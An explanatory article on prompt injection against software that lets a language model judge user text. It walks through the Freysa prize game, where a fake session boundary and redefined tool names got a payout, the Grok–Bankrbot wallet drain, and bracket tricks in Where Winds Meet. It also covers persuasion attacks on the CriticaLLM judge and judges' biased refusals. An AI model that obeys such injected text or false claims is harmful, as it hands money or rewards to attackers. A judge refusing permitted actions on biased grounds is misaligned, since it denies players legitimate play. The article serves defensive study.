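# Prompt injection through user-typed text in applications judged by a language model, and treating user input purely as data

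## How text to be judged can steer the model that judges it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The attacker writes text that the software handles as material to work on, such as a document to summarise or an answer to mark, but that changes what the model does, as an instruction would. Some games, essay graders and contests pass what a user types to a model and use its reply to decide whether the user wins, passes or collects money. A user of such a system can succeed without a good answer by writing something that makes the model report one.

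### From the text box to the verdict

Take a small invented game. The player sits in a locked cellar with a rope, a candle and a barrel of salt, and types a plan for getting out. The developer has written a fixed text with a gap at the end. It tells the model that it is the referee of an escape game, lists the three objects, asks for a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the plan is to work, and demands a reply of one number and nothing else. Then come the words "Player's plan" and the gap. When the player presses Enter, the following happens:

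1. The program copies the player's text into the gap. The result is a single string of characters, with the developer's sentences first and the player's after them. This string is the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives at once.
2. A tokenizer, an ordinary piece of code, cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary.
3. The model takes in the whole sequence of numbers and computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. The program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete.
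4. The program reads the reply as a score.
5. If the score is 7 or more, the program opens the cellar door and adds 50 coins to the player's account.

One player proposes burning through the door hinges with the candle and gets a 4. Another player offers no plan and instead writes a sentence telling the referee what score to give. All five steps handle that sentence the same way they handle a plan. The score depends on every token in the sequence, and the developer's rules are just earlier tokens in it.

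Commercial systems look more orderly than this because developers usually send a model a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "system" for the developer's directives and "user" for what the user typed. The developer of the cellar game could put the rules in a system message and the plan in a user message. But Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most openly available models, explains that a template turns the list into one string, with special marker tokens between the messages, before the text reaches the model: "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

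OpenAI (2025) documented the message format for its open gpt-oss models, in which token 200006 marks the start of a message and token 200008 comes just before its content. In OpenAI's sample sequence, the digit 2 is token 17, and the model receives markers and ordinary text together as one sequence of integers. A well-built program never converts typed characters into the reserved numbers, so the player cannot forge a marker. But markers work only because training taught the model to respond to them, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces them. The model has also learned, more or less reliably, to follow OpenAI's order of precedence for conflicting instructions, which puts system above developer and developer above user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify who is speaking more from the style of the writing than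 from the markers.

Real judging prompts have the same structure as the invented one. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prints the full prompt behind its dataset. The prompt opens by telling the model to be a fair judge, gives rules for writing feedback and a score from 0 to 4, and then has slots for the original request, the response to evaluate, and the scoring rubric, in that order. The response therefore sits inside the judge's own instructions, between the rules and the rubric.

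### Model judges and decision authority

A model judge is a model that scores, accepts or rejects a text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one text an absolute score, as in the cellar game. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. In reference-guided scoring, it compares a text with a model answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. Researchers adopted model judges mainly to evaluate the output of other models at a scale that human graders could not manage. Those responses were not usually written to fool the judge, but text from a player or an exam candidate may be.

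Decision authority is the power to cause the outcome, such as awarding points, granting a reward or sending money. It is easy to attribute to the wrong component. For a player trying to cheat in the cellar game, the model holds this authority, because its score determines whether the program opens the door and moves the coins, even though the model has no access to anyone's account. The model would lose this authority if, for example, the program computed the score itself and used the model only to write the referee's comments.

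*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing prompts, warns against making a model judge the sole arbiter of any high-stakes decision. Its reason is that judges make unintentional errors because of biases, such as favouring a response for its position in the prompt, and these biases can compound. It recommends checking the scores against human labels on a representative sample. That check is less useful against deliberate attacks, since a sample of ordinary answers may contain none.

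### Who writes the text, and how it arrives

In direct injection, the user types the steering text into the application. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside something the model processes on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a file. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless example of indirect injection. Howard's team made a five-question algebra quiz and, in one version of the PDF, added a sixth question that readers could not see but text-extraction software would find. They asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answer sheets. Both assistants noted something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

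Some definitions cover only indirect prompt injection. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who slips malicious instructions into the conversation. This makes sense for a personal assistant, which is supposed to follow the instructions its user types.

In a judged game, the developer uses the model to assess the user rather than to help them. Player text, meaning whatever a user types or submits to be judged, is therefore always untrusted, even though it arrives through the application's normal input. An injection in player text is direct because the player submits it straight to the application, but its motive is closer to that of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's screening software. Security specialists class the CV attack as indirect because the applicant has no access to that software. Both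 player and applicant have a stake in the verdict, but the player probably has the easier task, because a game shows a score after each attempt and usually allows another, while an applicant sends one CV and may never learn why it failed.

### The name

Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble had found it in classification tasks, where a model labels text, so the earliest documented case already involved a model giving verdicts. The public learned of the problem in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 print a taunt instead. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against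 GPT-3* (2022), by analogy with an older attack on databases. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter on 13 May, in a post by @himbodhisattva, whom Willison (2025) credits with coining it. Preamble published its correspondence on 22 September.

### The database attack and its cure

The older attack is SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database, such as finding the row for a certain username. A website that looks up users has to put what the visitor typed into such a command. The careless way is to join the first half of the command, the typed name and a closing quotation mark into one string. In Willison's example, the visitor types a quotation mark that ends the name early, followed by a second command that deletes the table of users. The database receives one string containing two commands and runs both.

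The cure is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go,

`select * from users where username = ?`

and hands over the typed text separately, as a value. The database now treats the typed text as a name to look for and as nothing else. If the visitor types a deletion command, the database searches for a user with a very strange name and finds nobody. This is an instruction-data boundary: a guarantee that text marked as data can never act as an instruction. It holds whatever the visitor types, and the developer does not have to anticipate any particular attack.

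In September 2022, Willison hoped language models would get an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries, with instructions and data passed as separate parameters. One of OpenAI's models already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but Willison noted in an update that injection through the input still worked. Separate parameters at the interface do not help much if the model sees both as one sequence. Within days he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post calling parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current model architectures.

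### The inherently confusable deputy

The fullest official statement of that view came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, warned security professionals against carrying over their habits from databases. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a developer can keep them separate. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers who join their instructions to untrusted content and then trust the reply are relying on a boundary that current models do not have. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and labels that mark some text as data can all lower the risk,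 but David C argues that they all try to impose the idea of "data" on a technology that does not distinguish it from instructions.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident behind the term. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so its operators let it write to any file in the directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

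Hardy traced the loss to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and being unable to keep them apart. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault similarly, as a program passing on a request without preserving where it came from, and so appearing to be the source. The referee in the cellar game fits this closely. The developer lets the model's score open the door, which a player cannot do directly. If the player's text gets the model to output a 10, the program receives a 10 from the referee, with no record of who asked for it.

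Hardy's remedy does not work for a language model, which is David C's main point. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a separate "capability" for each file, a kind of key that both identifies the file and permits writing to it. The compiler would use its own key for the statistics and a key supplied by the user for the debugging output. A user with no access to the billing file would have no key to supply for it. A prompt has no place for such keys, because the developer's wishes and the player's wishes both reach the model as text and both influence its single reply. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable", arguing that it cannot be repaired as an ordinary confused deputy can.

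Developers should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and should distrust any product that promises to stop it. They should focus mainly on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. If an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule is awkward to apply to a model judge. Players may not award themselves coins, so a model that has read a player's answer should not be able to award coins either, but that is the job the developer gave it.

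The argument rests on how models work and contains no measurements, so it supports a claim about guarantees but leaves open how often attacks succeed. A model could in principle lack any hard boundary and still resist nearly every attempt. David C writes of "current" models and says only that there is "a good chance" of prompt injection never having a proper fix. A different kind of model might do better. Preamble recalls in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* that its early designs separated "trusted" from "untrusted" tokens. For the models that companies sell, the developers' view is close to the NCSC's. Two weeks after David C's post, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", an admission with no obvious commercial benefit. The NCSC has kept to the same course. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for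 Agentic AI Systems* that the agency was calling for isolation, human oversight and tight limits on access for models that act on their own.

David C's description of SQL injection as rare in websites today is perhaps too optimistic. In March 2024 the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA were still urging software makers to eliminate it. But SQL injection survives where developers leave out an existing fix, while developers of model judges have no equivalent fix to apply.

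### What to ask of a system with a model judge

How serious a prompt injection flaw is depends on whether the text being judged can change the model's verdict, what that verdict controls, and whether the attacker has to give the model an instruction or only make a false statement.

Researchers usually measure whether text can change a judge's verdict by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker got the outcome sought. In experiments where models review scientific papers, the results vary greatly by model. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) found that text planted in papers moved the scores of several open models, including Mistral-Small-22B and Gemma-3-27B, from rejection to acceptance. Proprietary models mostly kept their decisions, though their scores shifted slightly. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested papers that had scored low without an attack and found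 that injected text substantially raised the scores from several models and reduced the criticism in the written reviews. In its closer tests on Gemini-3-Flash, the result depended on the text's position and, most of all, on its wording, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Even small shifts matter when a threshold turns the score into a decision. In the cellar game, one extra point earns 50 coins for a player on 6 but nothing for a player on 3.

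**What does the verdict control?** OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows a distinction from conventional security. An attack needs both a source, through which the attacker can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that is dangerous if misused. A model judge always has a source because it has to read the player's text, so the developer's main choice is the sink, meaning what the verdict can trigger. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some of the lies to succeed, so it uses ordinary software to cap the refunds. In the cellar game, a successful injection costs the developer 50 coins of play money, but it would cost more if players could redeem the coins for cash.

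**Does the attacker need an instruction?** The early examples all contained an order to the model. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, which deceives people with a plausible story. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting and claims that the recipient's assistant already has full authorisation to submit an employee's details elsewhere. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. OpenAI observes that filtering out such a message becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The email still included a request alongside its false claim.

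A player can also steer the model without giving it an instruction. Suppose the plan in the cellar game says that the door was never locked and the player walks out. A model that accepts this claim will give a high score while following the developer's rules exactly. Whether this counts as cheating or inventive play depends on the game, and the developer may not have decided. An instruction-data boundary would not help here, because the text is data that happens to be false. Similarly, a parameterised database query prevents the name a visitor types from running as a command, but it doesn't prevent the visitor from typing somebody else's name.

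## Freysa: a model that could pay out the prize (2024)

The online game Freysa opened on 22 November 2024. Its makers gave a language model, also named Freysa, control over a pool of the cryptocurrency ether and told it never to release any. Anyone could pay to send the model a message, and the first person whose message led it to approve a transfer would get the whole pool. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, described the game as effectively a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive.

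### The rules of the game

The makers published the model's instructions, and Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's README file, reproduces them. The makers told the model to decide whether to send the user money and to assume that a financial team would act on the decision. But they also wrote, "Under no circumstances agree to give people money," and added that the model would fail if it decided to pay, regardless of anything anyone said, and that this rule could not change.

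The model also had two tools, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer. A tool is a function that the developer's program runs when the model writes the function's name in a set format. When the model called approveTransfer, the program sent the pool to the author of the latest message and the game ended.

According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, up to $4,500. The pool started at $3,000, and the game added 70% of every fee to it. Half of the other 30% went back to the players and half went towards future rounds, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. A message could have at most 1,000 characters.

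### What the players paid

The game lasted about a week and drew 482 messages from 195 people. The last message won 13.19 ether. The Block valued the prize at $47,316 and Willison at around $45,000, probably because they used different exchange rates.

Reports differ more on the fees. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* reports that they eventually reached $4,500 and averaged $418.93 per message. Neither figure fits the pricing rule, which appears in the same form in The Block and in SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, another summary of the README. Under that rule, the 482nd message cost 10 × 1.0078^481 dollars, or about $420, and the fee would not have reached the cap until message 788. The 482 fees total about $53,000, an average of $110. An average of $418.93 would have added about $141,000 to the pool, three times the actual prize. Since $418.93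 is so close to $420, it is probably the price of one late message.

Willison gives the last fee as $444.36 and The Block as $449.22, both 6 or 7% above the fee the rule implies. The rule also implies a final pool of about $40,000, about $7,000 less than The Block's figure. A rise in the price of ether during the week could explain part of both gaps, but probably not all of the gap in the pool.

The fees made late attempts a worse bet than early ones, even though the pool had grown. The first player paid $10 to try for $3,000, which was worth it for anyone with a better than 1 in 300 chance of winning. By the end, a player needed a chance of roughly 1 in 105 to break even.

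### Why the last message worked

In most of the failed messages, players tried to talk the model out of its rule. Bitcoinist's *Only In Crypto* describes players who posed as security auditors warning of a critical vulnerability, argued that a transfer would not break any rule, or searched the published prompt for loopholes. The Block quotes one player who told the model that it would "transcend mere compliance" by paying.

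The winner, who used the account name p0pular.eth, left the rule in place. Willison found what he thought was the winning conversation in the site's source code. The message began with text imitating the end of one session and the start of another in an administrator's terminal. It told the model to reply only with a tool call, which excluded the usual refusal. It then repeated that the model must protect the treasury, but redefined approveTransfer as the tool for incoming money and rejectTransfer as the tool for outgoing money. It ended with an offer to contribute $100.

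Under those definitions, approveTransfer was the right response to a contribution, so the model called it. The redefinition had not changed the program, and approveTransfer still paid out the pool. p0pular.eth received all of it and never contributed the $100.

The fake session boundary was ordinary typed text with no real message markers. It may have worked anyway because it was formatted like a system's own output. That would fit Ye and colleagues' finding about style, though they did not study Freysa.

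The redefinition exploited a different weakness. A model's only information about a tool is text, which includes the tool's name, any description the developer supplies, and whatever else the prompt contains about it. The name "approveTransfer" does not indicate the direction of the transfer. The player supplied a false one, and the model could not check it against the function's code. The message therefore combined orders about the reply with a false statement about what the reply would do, and the false statement made a payout look compatible with the rule.

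In PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress described the winning strategy as asking the model to ignore all previous instructions. The fake new session did something like that, but his description leaves out that the message also restated the most important instruction and relied on the model following it. A more strictly worded ban on payouts might therefore have made little difference, though a single success does not show which parts of the message were necessary.

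One successful message was enough to lose the entire prize pool, so the only number that mattered for protecting it was how many attempts came before the first success, which was 481. The attack success rate of 1 in 482, about 0.2%, would look good in a test report despite the total loss. Players could also study the prompt and the source code between attempts, so the 482 messages were not independent draws from a fixed set of attacks.

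### The missing check

Freysa's makers wrote the rule as a sentence in the prompt and relied on one model to interpret it, decide whether a message fell under it and trigger the transfer. Starlog infers from the README that there was no human approval, second signature or output filter after the model's decision, which fits what happened.

One check in code would have stopped the winning message. Before running approveTransfer, the program could have compared the sending and receiving wallets and refused any transfer out of the treasury. The program needs both addresses to make a transfer, and nothing a player writes about the purpose of a tool changes them. The model would still have called the function, but the prize pool would have stayed in the treasury.

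The only use of approveTransfer was to pay out the pool, so a ban on outgoing transfers would have made the game impossible to win. Players would have been paying up to several hundred dollars a message for a prize that nobody could collect. The makers were selling the chance to get past a model whose only defence was its instructions. According to Starlog, they wrote in their README that safety developers routinely break system prompts. They also planned for the model holding out. After 1,500 messages, an hour without a new one would end the game, with 10% of the pool going to the last sender and the rest to all players in proportion to the messages they had sent. Willison is usually sceptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden, but he noted that anyone could inspect Freysa's prompt and code.

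A narrower check would have kept the game winnable. The program could have required the model to state the direction and amount of the transfer with each call, and discarded the call if they did not match the transaction. On the last message, the model would presumably have reported $100 coming in, while the program was about to send 13.19 ether out. A player who got the model to approve a payment and report it as outgoing would still have won. It is debatable whether this would have made a better game, since p0pular.eth's misdirection was arguably more inventive than another plea for the money.

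*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives some evidence of how well a check in code protects a payment agent. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attack messages from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to get an agent at a simulated bank to send money where its policy did not allow. Uchibeke then replayed the messages against 14 models, with and without code that compared each requested transfer with the policy before executing it. At the three levels where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models alone paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, there were no such payments in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 runs included a successful payment, so the code was not simply blocking every transfer.

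Uchibeke's company makes the check, so an independent replication would be useful, but the outcome is easy to verify because it is a record of where money went. Two of the 790 attack sessions at those levels produced half of the forbidden payments, which resembles Freysa, where one of 195 players found something that worked. A list of permitted recipients would not be enough for a judged game, because the player is a legitimate recipient and the list can't determine whether the player has won.

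### Later rounds

The makers ran the game again with changes, and people kept winning. In Act II they lowered the maximum fee to $20 because the cost of the first round had scared players off. Someone won $12,920 in what The Block describes as a similar way. Act III replaced the payout rule with the goal of getting the model to say "I love you" in a five-message conversation. The makers hid the prompt at first and revealed it over seven days, and the winner took $20,843. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes a larger contest in February 2025, with a pool of over $200,000, in which more than 1,200 AI "Twins" represented the players, who could only watch.

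*Freysa AI Explained*, a blog post by the payment company Plisio, mentions a smaller model that screened messages for injections before they reached Freysa. The post gets the date of the first win wrong. It is unclear when the makers added the screening model. If it was already running in the early rounds, the winners of those rounds got past two models.

### Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026

Geftic argued that there was nothing new to learn from Freysa, because AI used in finance already had safeguards that would have blocked the attack. About a year and a half later, a live payment agent turned out to lack one of these safeguards.

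Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot announced that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* valued the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* at $150,000 to $200,000.

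The attacker's post is gone, so this account relies on reports by others. In CryptoSlate's reconstruction, Grok's wallet already held a Bankr membership token that expanded what it could transfer. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply that contained a request to send the tokens and a tag for Bankrbot. Bankrbot read the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* differs only in that the attacker reportedly sent the membership token to the wallet first.

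Grok produced a translation, which is harmless in most settings, and had no payment tool of its own. The money moved because Bankrbot gave Grok's words the authority of Grok's account, although a stranger had in effect written them, which makes this another confused deputy. Unlike in Freysa, no model was judging anything and nobody had invited the attack. In both cases, however, a stranger's text determined a model's output, the output triggered a payment, and no code in between checked whether the recipient should get the money.

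Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded block on replies from Grok, meant to stop one model from passing an injection to another. A rewrite of the agent omitted this partial defence. Such an omission is easy to miss because legitimate transactions work just as well without the block.

0xDeployer reported that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. The recovery depended on people's actions after the transfer. Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. Its documentation also describes lists of permitted recipients. If such a list had been active on Grok's wallet, it would have blocked a transfer to any unlisted address, however the request was encoded.

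## Where Winds Meet and CriticaLLM: a model that decides whether the player succeeded

Freysa charged its players for every message and paid the winner in real money. Where Winds Meet gave models a similar job, with a much larger audience and far smaller prizes. Everstone Studio developed this free action role-playing game, set in tenth-century China, and launched it with the publisher NetEase in November 2025. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* put the number of people playing at once on the Steam store at around 190,000. (NPCs are non-player characters, the ones the program controls.)

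### Characters that give gifts when satisfied

Most characters in the game speak scripted lines, but those with a golden icon open a chat window where the player can type or dictate anything. According to Sportskeeda's *Where Winds Meet Friendship system guide*, the window shows a summary of the character's preferences and mood, along with a few suggested replies. The character has a problem or sets a task, and a player who deals with it gains a friend. The friend then sends minor weekly gifts, such as a book that raises the player's intelligence score by one point.

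AllThings.How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* explains that each conversation has a hidden condition for success. Zhao Dali, a guard who thinks he will never find a wife, has to be convinced that he has a chance. Players have convinced him with sincere encouragement, but also with invented martial arts contests and secret admirers. Li Laizuo, a self-satisfied officer, has to accept commands that were not his own idea, and the game's hint is to pose as a leader of his order.

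Accounts differ on how the game detects success. Spilled.gg's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* reports that the chats have no quest conditions behind them and that the model alone decides when to give the reward. This is compatible with the hidden condition AllThings.How describes if the game checks that condition only against the conversation. Both tricks that players found would work on such a system.

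### The echo and the brackets

A Reddit user called Hakkix found that a player could get through a conversation by repeating the end of each of the character's lines as a question. PCGamesN reported that after enough of these questions, the character expressed gratitude and ended the chat. Players compared the method to the speech of Solid Snake, the hero of the Metal Gear games.

Mein-MMO's *A trick in Where Winds Meet makes side missions much easier* reports that the characters reveal more information to keep the conversation going. This is a more useful clue to how a text-predicting program behaves than PCGamesN's suggestion that the character was either confused or exasperated. Each time the player echoed the character, the model probably wrote more about the character's problem, until the conversation contained a solution. A check that looks only for a solution would pass at that point,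 even though the player had contributed nothing.

The other trick copied the brackets that the characters use for gestures and facial expressions. A Reddit user called Proximis used them for events. Notebookcheck's *Players learn how to outwit every NPC in Where Winds Meet* describes a chat with Lie Buxi, who was searching for two missing brothers. Proximis wrote in brackets that the brothers had suddenly appeared. Lie Buxi accepted this and thanked the player, and the quest was complete. A similar line resolved the case of a missing father. Until then, bracketed text in the conversation had always described what was happening, so the model had a pattern to continue.

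PCGamesN called the bracket method certain to work, but Mein-MMO noted that the game may require a minimum number of messages before a character becomes friendly. Nobody seems to have measured a success rate. The evidence is mostly players' Reddit posts, where failed attempts are less likely to appear.

### False reports of game state

Proximis's message was a false report of game state rather than an order to the model. It stated as fact something about the game that the program could have recorded for itself. GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* says the characters think the player has completed the bracketed actions "without actually doing anything".

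In a conventional quest, the program keeps a variable for each condition, such as whether a certain chest is in the player's bag. Whether the character thanks the player depends on that variable, and nothing the player types changes it. Two text games, IF:CARGO and Latent Space, do this kind of check in their engines and use a model only to interpret the player's words. Where Winds Meet did not check the bracketed sentence against a record.

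The game may have had no record of the brothers to check. They possibly existed only in the conversation, in which case the player's claim about them was roughly as authoritative as the character's. Some tasks consist entirely of talk. Spilled.gg mentions a merchant who needs advice on where to store food, and a cellar is a good answer. The game can't check whether advice is good by reading a variable, so something has to assess the text. But PCGamesN also describes characters who ask the player to hide some treasure or come back with more experience, and a role-playing game normally tracks both in code.

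Training the model to reject false statements would not fix the problem, because the player is sometimes supposed to lie, as when telling the officer Li Laizuo that they are his superior. The officer should believe that lie, but the game should not accept a bracketed claim that he has already obeyed. If one model both plays the officer and decides whether the player has won, it receives both statements in the same way.

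The tricks did little damage, since the chats are optional and a player gains only small items. A player who fails can clear the conversation with a reset button and start again without penalty. It is unclear whether Everstone has changed the system since, and no outlet appears to have reported a fix. Where Winds Meet's *Version 1.2 (January 8th) Bug fixes and Optimizations* (2026) announces a pause button and a text log for quest dialogue, neither of which would stop a false report.

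Another developer, SpiralAI, responded by warning its players. Its phone game RyzaChat, released in Japan in August 2026, lets people talk with the heroine of the Atelier Ryza series. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that the company confirmed cases of "prompt injection" by players seeking explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. SpiralAI asked people to review its terms of service and said it would work with the authorities on serious cases. A warning may deter people who post forbidden replies on social media, but it would be less useful in Where Winds Meet, where players are meant to improvise.

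### CriticaLLM: a separate judge

In a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, players say what their characters attempt, and a person called the game master describes the world, applies the rules and decides what happens. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to language models, using simplified rules. A game-master model writes the story and runs the game, and a judge model accepts or rejects each action a player types.

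The judge receives the player's text along with the character's description, what the character can see and the current state of the game. It answers questions about the action and classifies it as valid or invalid. If the action is valid, the program forwards the text to the game-master model. If not, the player gets a written reason for the refusal. In a fight, a 20-sided die decides the outcome of a valid action.

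In combat, a player who fools the judge gains only a chance to roll the die. Berlaimont and colleagues describe no such roll for actions during exploration, so the judge's approval probably matters more there. The approved text also goes to the game-master model and could steer that model too, but the researchers tested attacks only against the judge.

CriticaLLM's judge receives a description of the game state from the program, which the characters in Where Winds Meet apparently lacked. A player's claim to be standing beside a chest may contradict that description. But the claim and the description reach the model in the same prompt, so the model may still treat the claim as true.

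The program could check some rules without the judge model. CriticaLLM's code lays out each map in squares and already groups things within three squares of each other. Several of the paper's sample attacks are attempts to open a chest from two squares away. A model may be needed to identify which chest the player means, but ordinary code could then check whether that chest is within the permitted reach.

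### Eleven ways to persuade the judge

Berlaimont and colleagues tested the judge with eleven kinds of persuasion, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Kinds in the test | What the player's text does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | Begging, humour, flattery, pressure | Pleads, jokes, compliments the model or declares an emergency |
| Claims about rules or state | Lying, contextualisation, standardisation, relativising | Cites a rule that supposedly allows the action, gives the character a convenient skill, says other games permit it, or plays down the breach |
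| Claimed authority | Authority | Tells the judge that it has a duty to go along with the player |
| Forged output fields | Cheating | Imitates the data field in which the judge reports its verdict |
| Rewording | Rewording | Describes the forbidden action in different terms |

Few of these depend on giving the model an order, and the kinds overlap. In the paper's example of humour, the character stretches an arm across the room like a cartoon hero, and the player then writes that the amused game master allowed it. This resembles the bracket trick in Where Winds Meet, except that the invented event is the referee's decision.

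The researchers used ten prompts of each kind and ran each prompt 20 times on each of four models, for a total of 8,800 verdicts. They repeated the prompts because a model can give different verdicts on the same one. The repetitions show how consistently a model judges a given prompt, but ten prompts per kind are a small sample of what players might write.

The four judges usually refused the forbidden action. Gemma 2 did best, and Llama 3.3 allowed the action much more often, even though it is larger, with 70 billion parameters to Gemma 2's 9 billion. The other two judges were Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini. All four models were old by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, and its price comparison uses rates from May 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models a developer would choose now.

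The result is also weak evidence that Gemma 2 had good judgment. Every action in the test was forbidden, so a judge that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Berlaimont and colleagues report no comparison in which the player requested the same actions without persuasion, so some of the approvals may have been mistakes the judge would have made anyway.

Other research supports the idea that persuasion itself matters. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) examined seven persuasion techniques placed inside the answers being evaluated and concluded that they can systematically bias model judges. The techniques included claims of majority support, flattery, pity and appeals to authority, all of which closely resemble techniques in the CriticaLLM test.

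A player may sway the model without meaning to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and changed the accompanying text. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as text written to persuade. If this carries over to games, a filter for manipulative language would miss much of the text that misleads the model, since honest players explain their actions too.

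### What a strict judge refuses

A judge can also wrongly reject an action when no one is attacking it. In one CriticaLLM game, the judge rejected a female character's attempt to leave the group and explore, on the grounds that it was not advisable for a girl to explore the dungeon alone. It accepted the same action from a male character. In another case, it stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical beings.

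The ghost refusal suggests why fantasy is difficult for any judge. The judge has to reject convenient inventions from players while accepting the inventions that make up the game. One of the test attacks is the claim that Razorg, an experienced thief, knows how to open basic locks without tools. Many human game masters would probably accept that from a thief, so the ruling should depend on whether Razorg really is one, which the program could look up in the character's description.

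Nine experienced players, all volunteers, tried the full game and answered a questionnaire. All nine had actions rejected as incoherent. When asked whether the rejections were legitimate, six answered "rather yes", two "rather no" and one "no". Six thought the checks helped immersion and three did not. Five leaned towards saying that the game failed to understand what they intended.

The players also said whether it was easy to get past the checks: three answered "yes", three "rather yes", two "rather no" and one "no". Two thirds therefore found it at least fairly easy. The paper does not discuss these answers, and concludes that it has demonstrated the judge's robustness. The group had only nine players, who gave their impressions rather than a count of successful attempts. According to the paper, most of them were also playing fairly.

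The mismatch may arise because the test prompts were fixed, while a player receives a reason with each refusal and can rewrite the action to address it. This gives a cheating player some of the advantages of an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Removing the reasons would make this harder, but honest players would then have to guess why a ghost is immune to arrows.

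### En-join: wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Isaza-Giraldo, Bala and Pereira (2025), in *Meta-Evaluating Local LLMs*, measured both kinds of error in En-join, a game about communities that share energy. A character describes a problem and the player types a solution. The model that plays the character also judges the solution, and its prompt requires it to begin every reply with the verdict, either "Success!" or "Fail".

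The researchers took three of the game's nine levels and wrote six answers for each, none of them an attack. An energy expert rated half of the answers good and half bad. The researchers ran every answer 20 times on each of five small models that can run on a player's own computer, for a total of 1,800 verdicts.

| Model | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
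| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 44% | 31% | 57% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 90% | 84% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 (14 billion) | 71% | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 53% | 2% | 76% |
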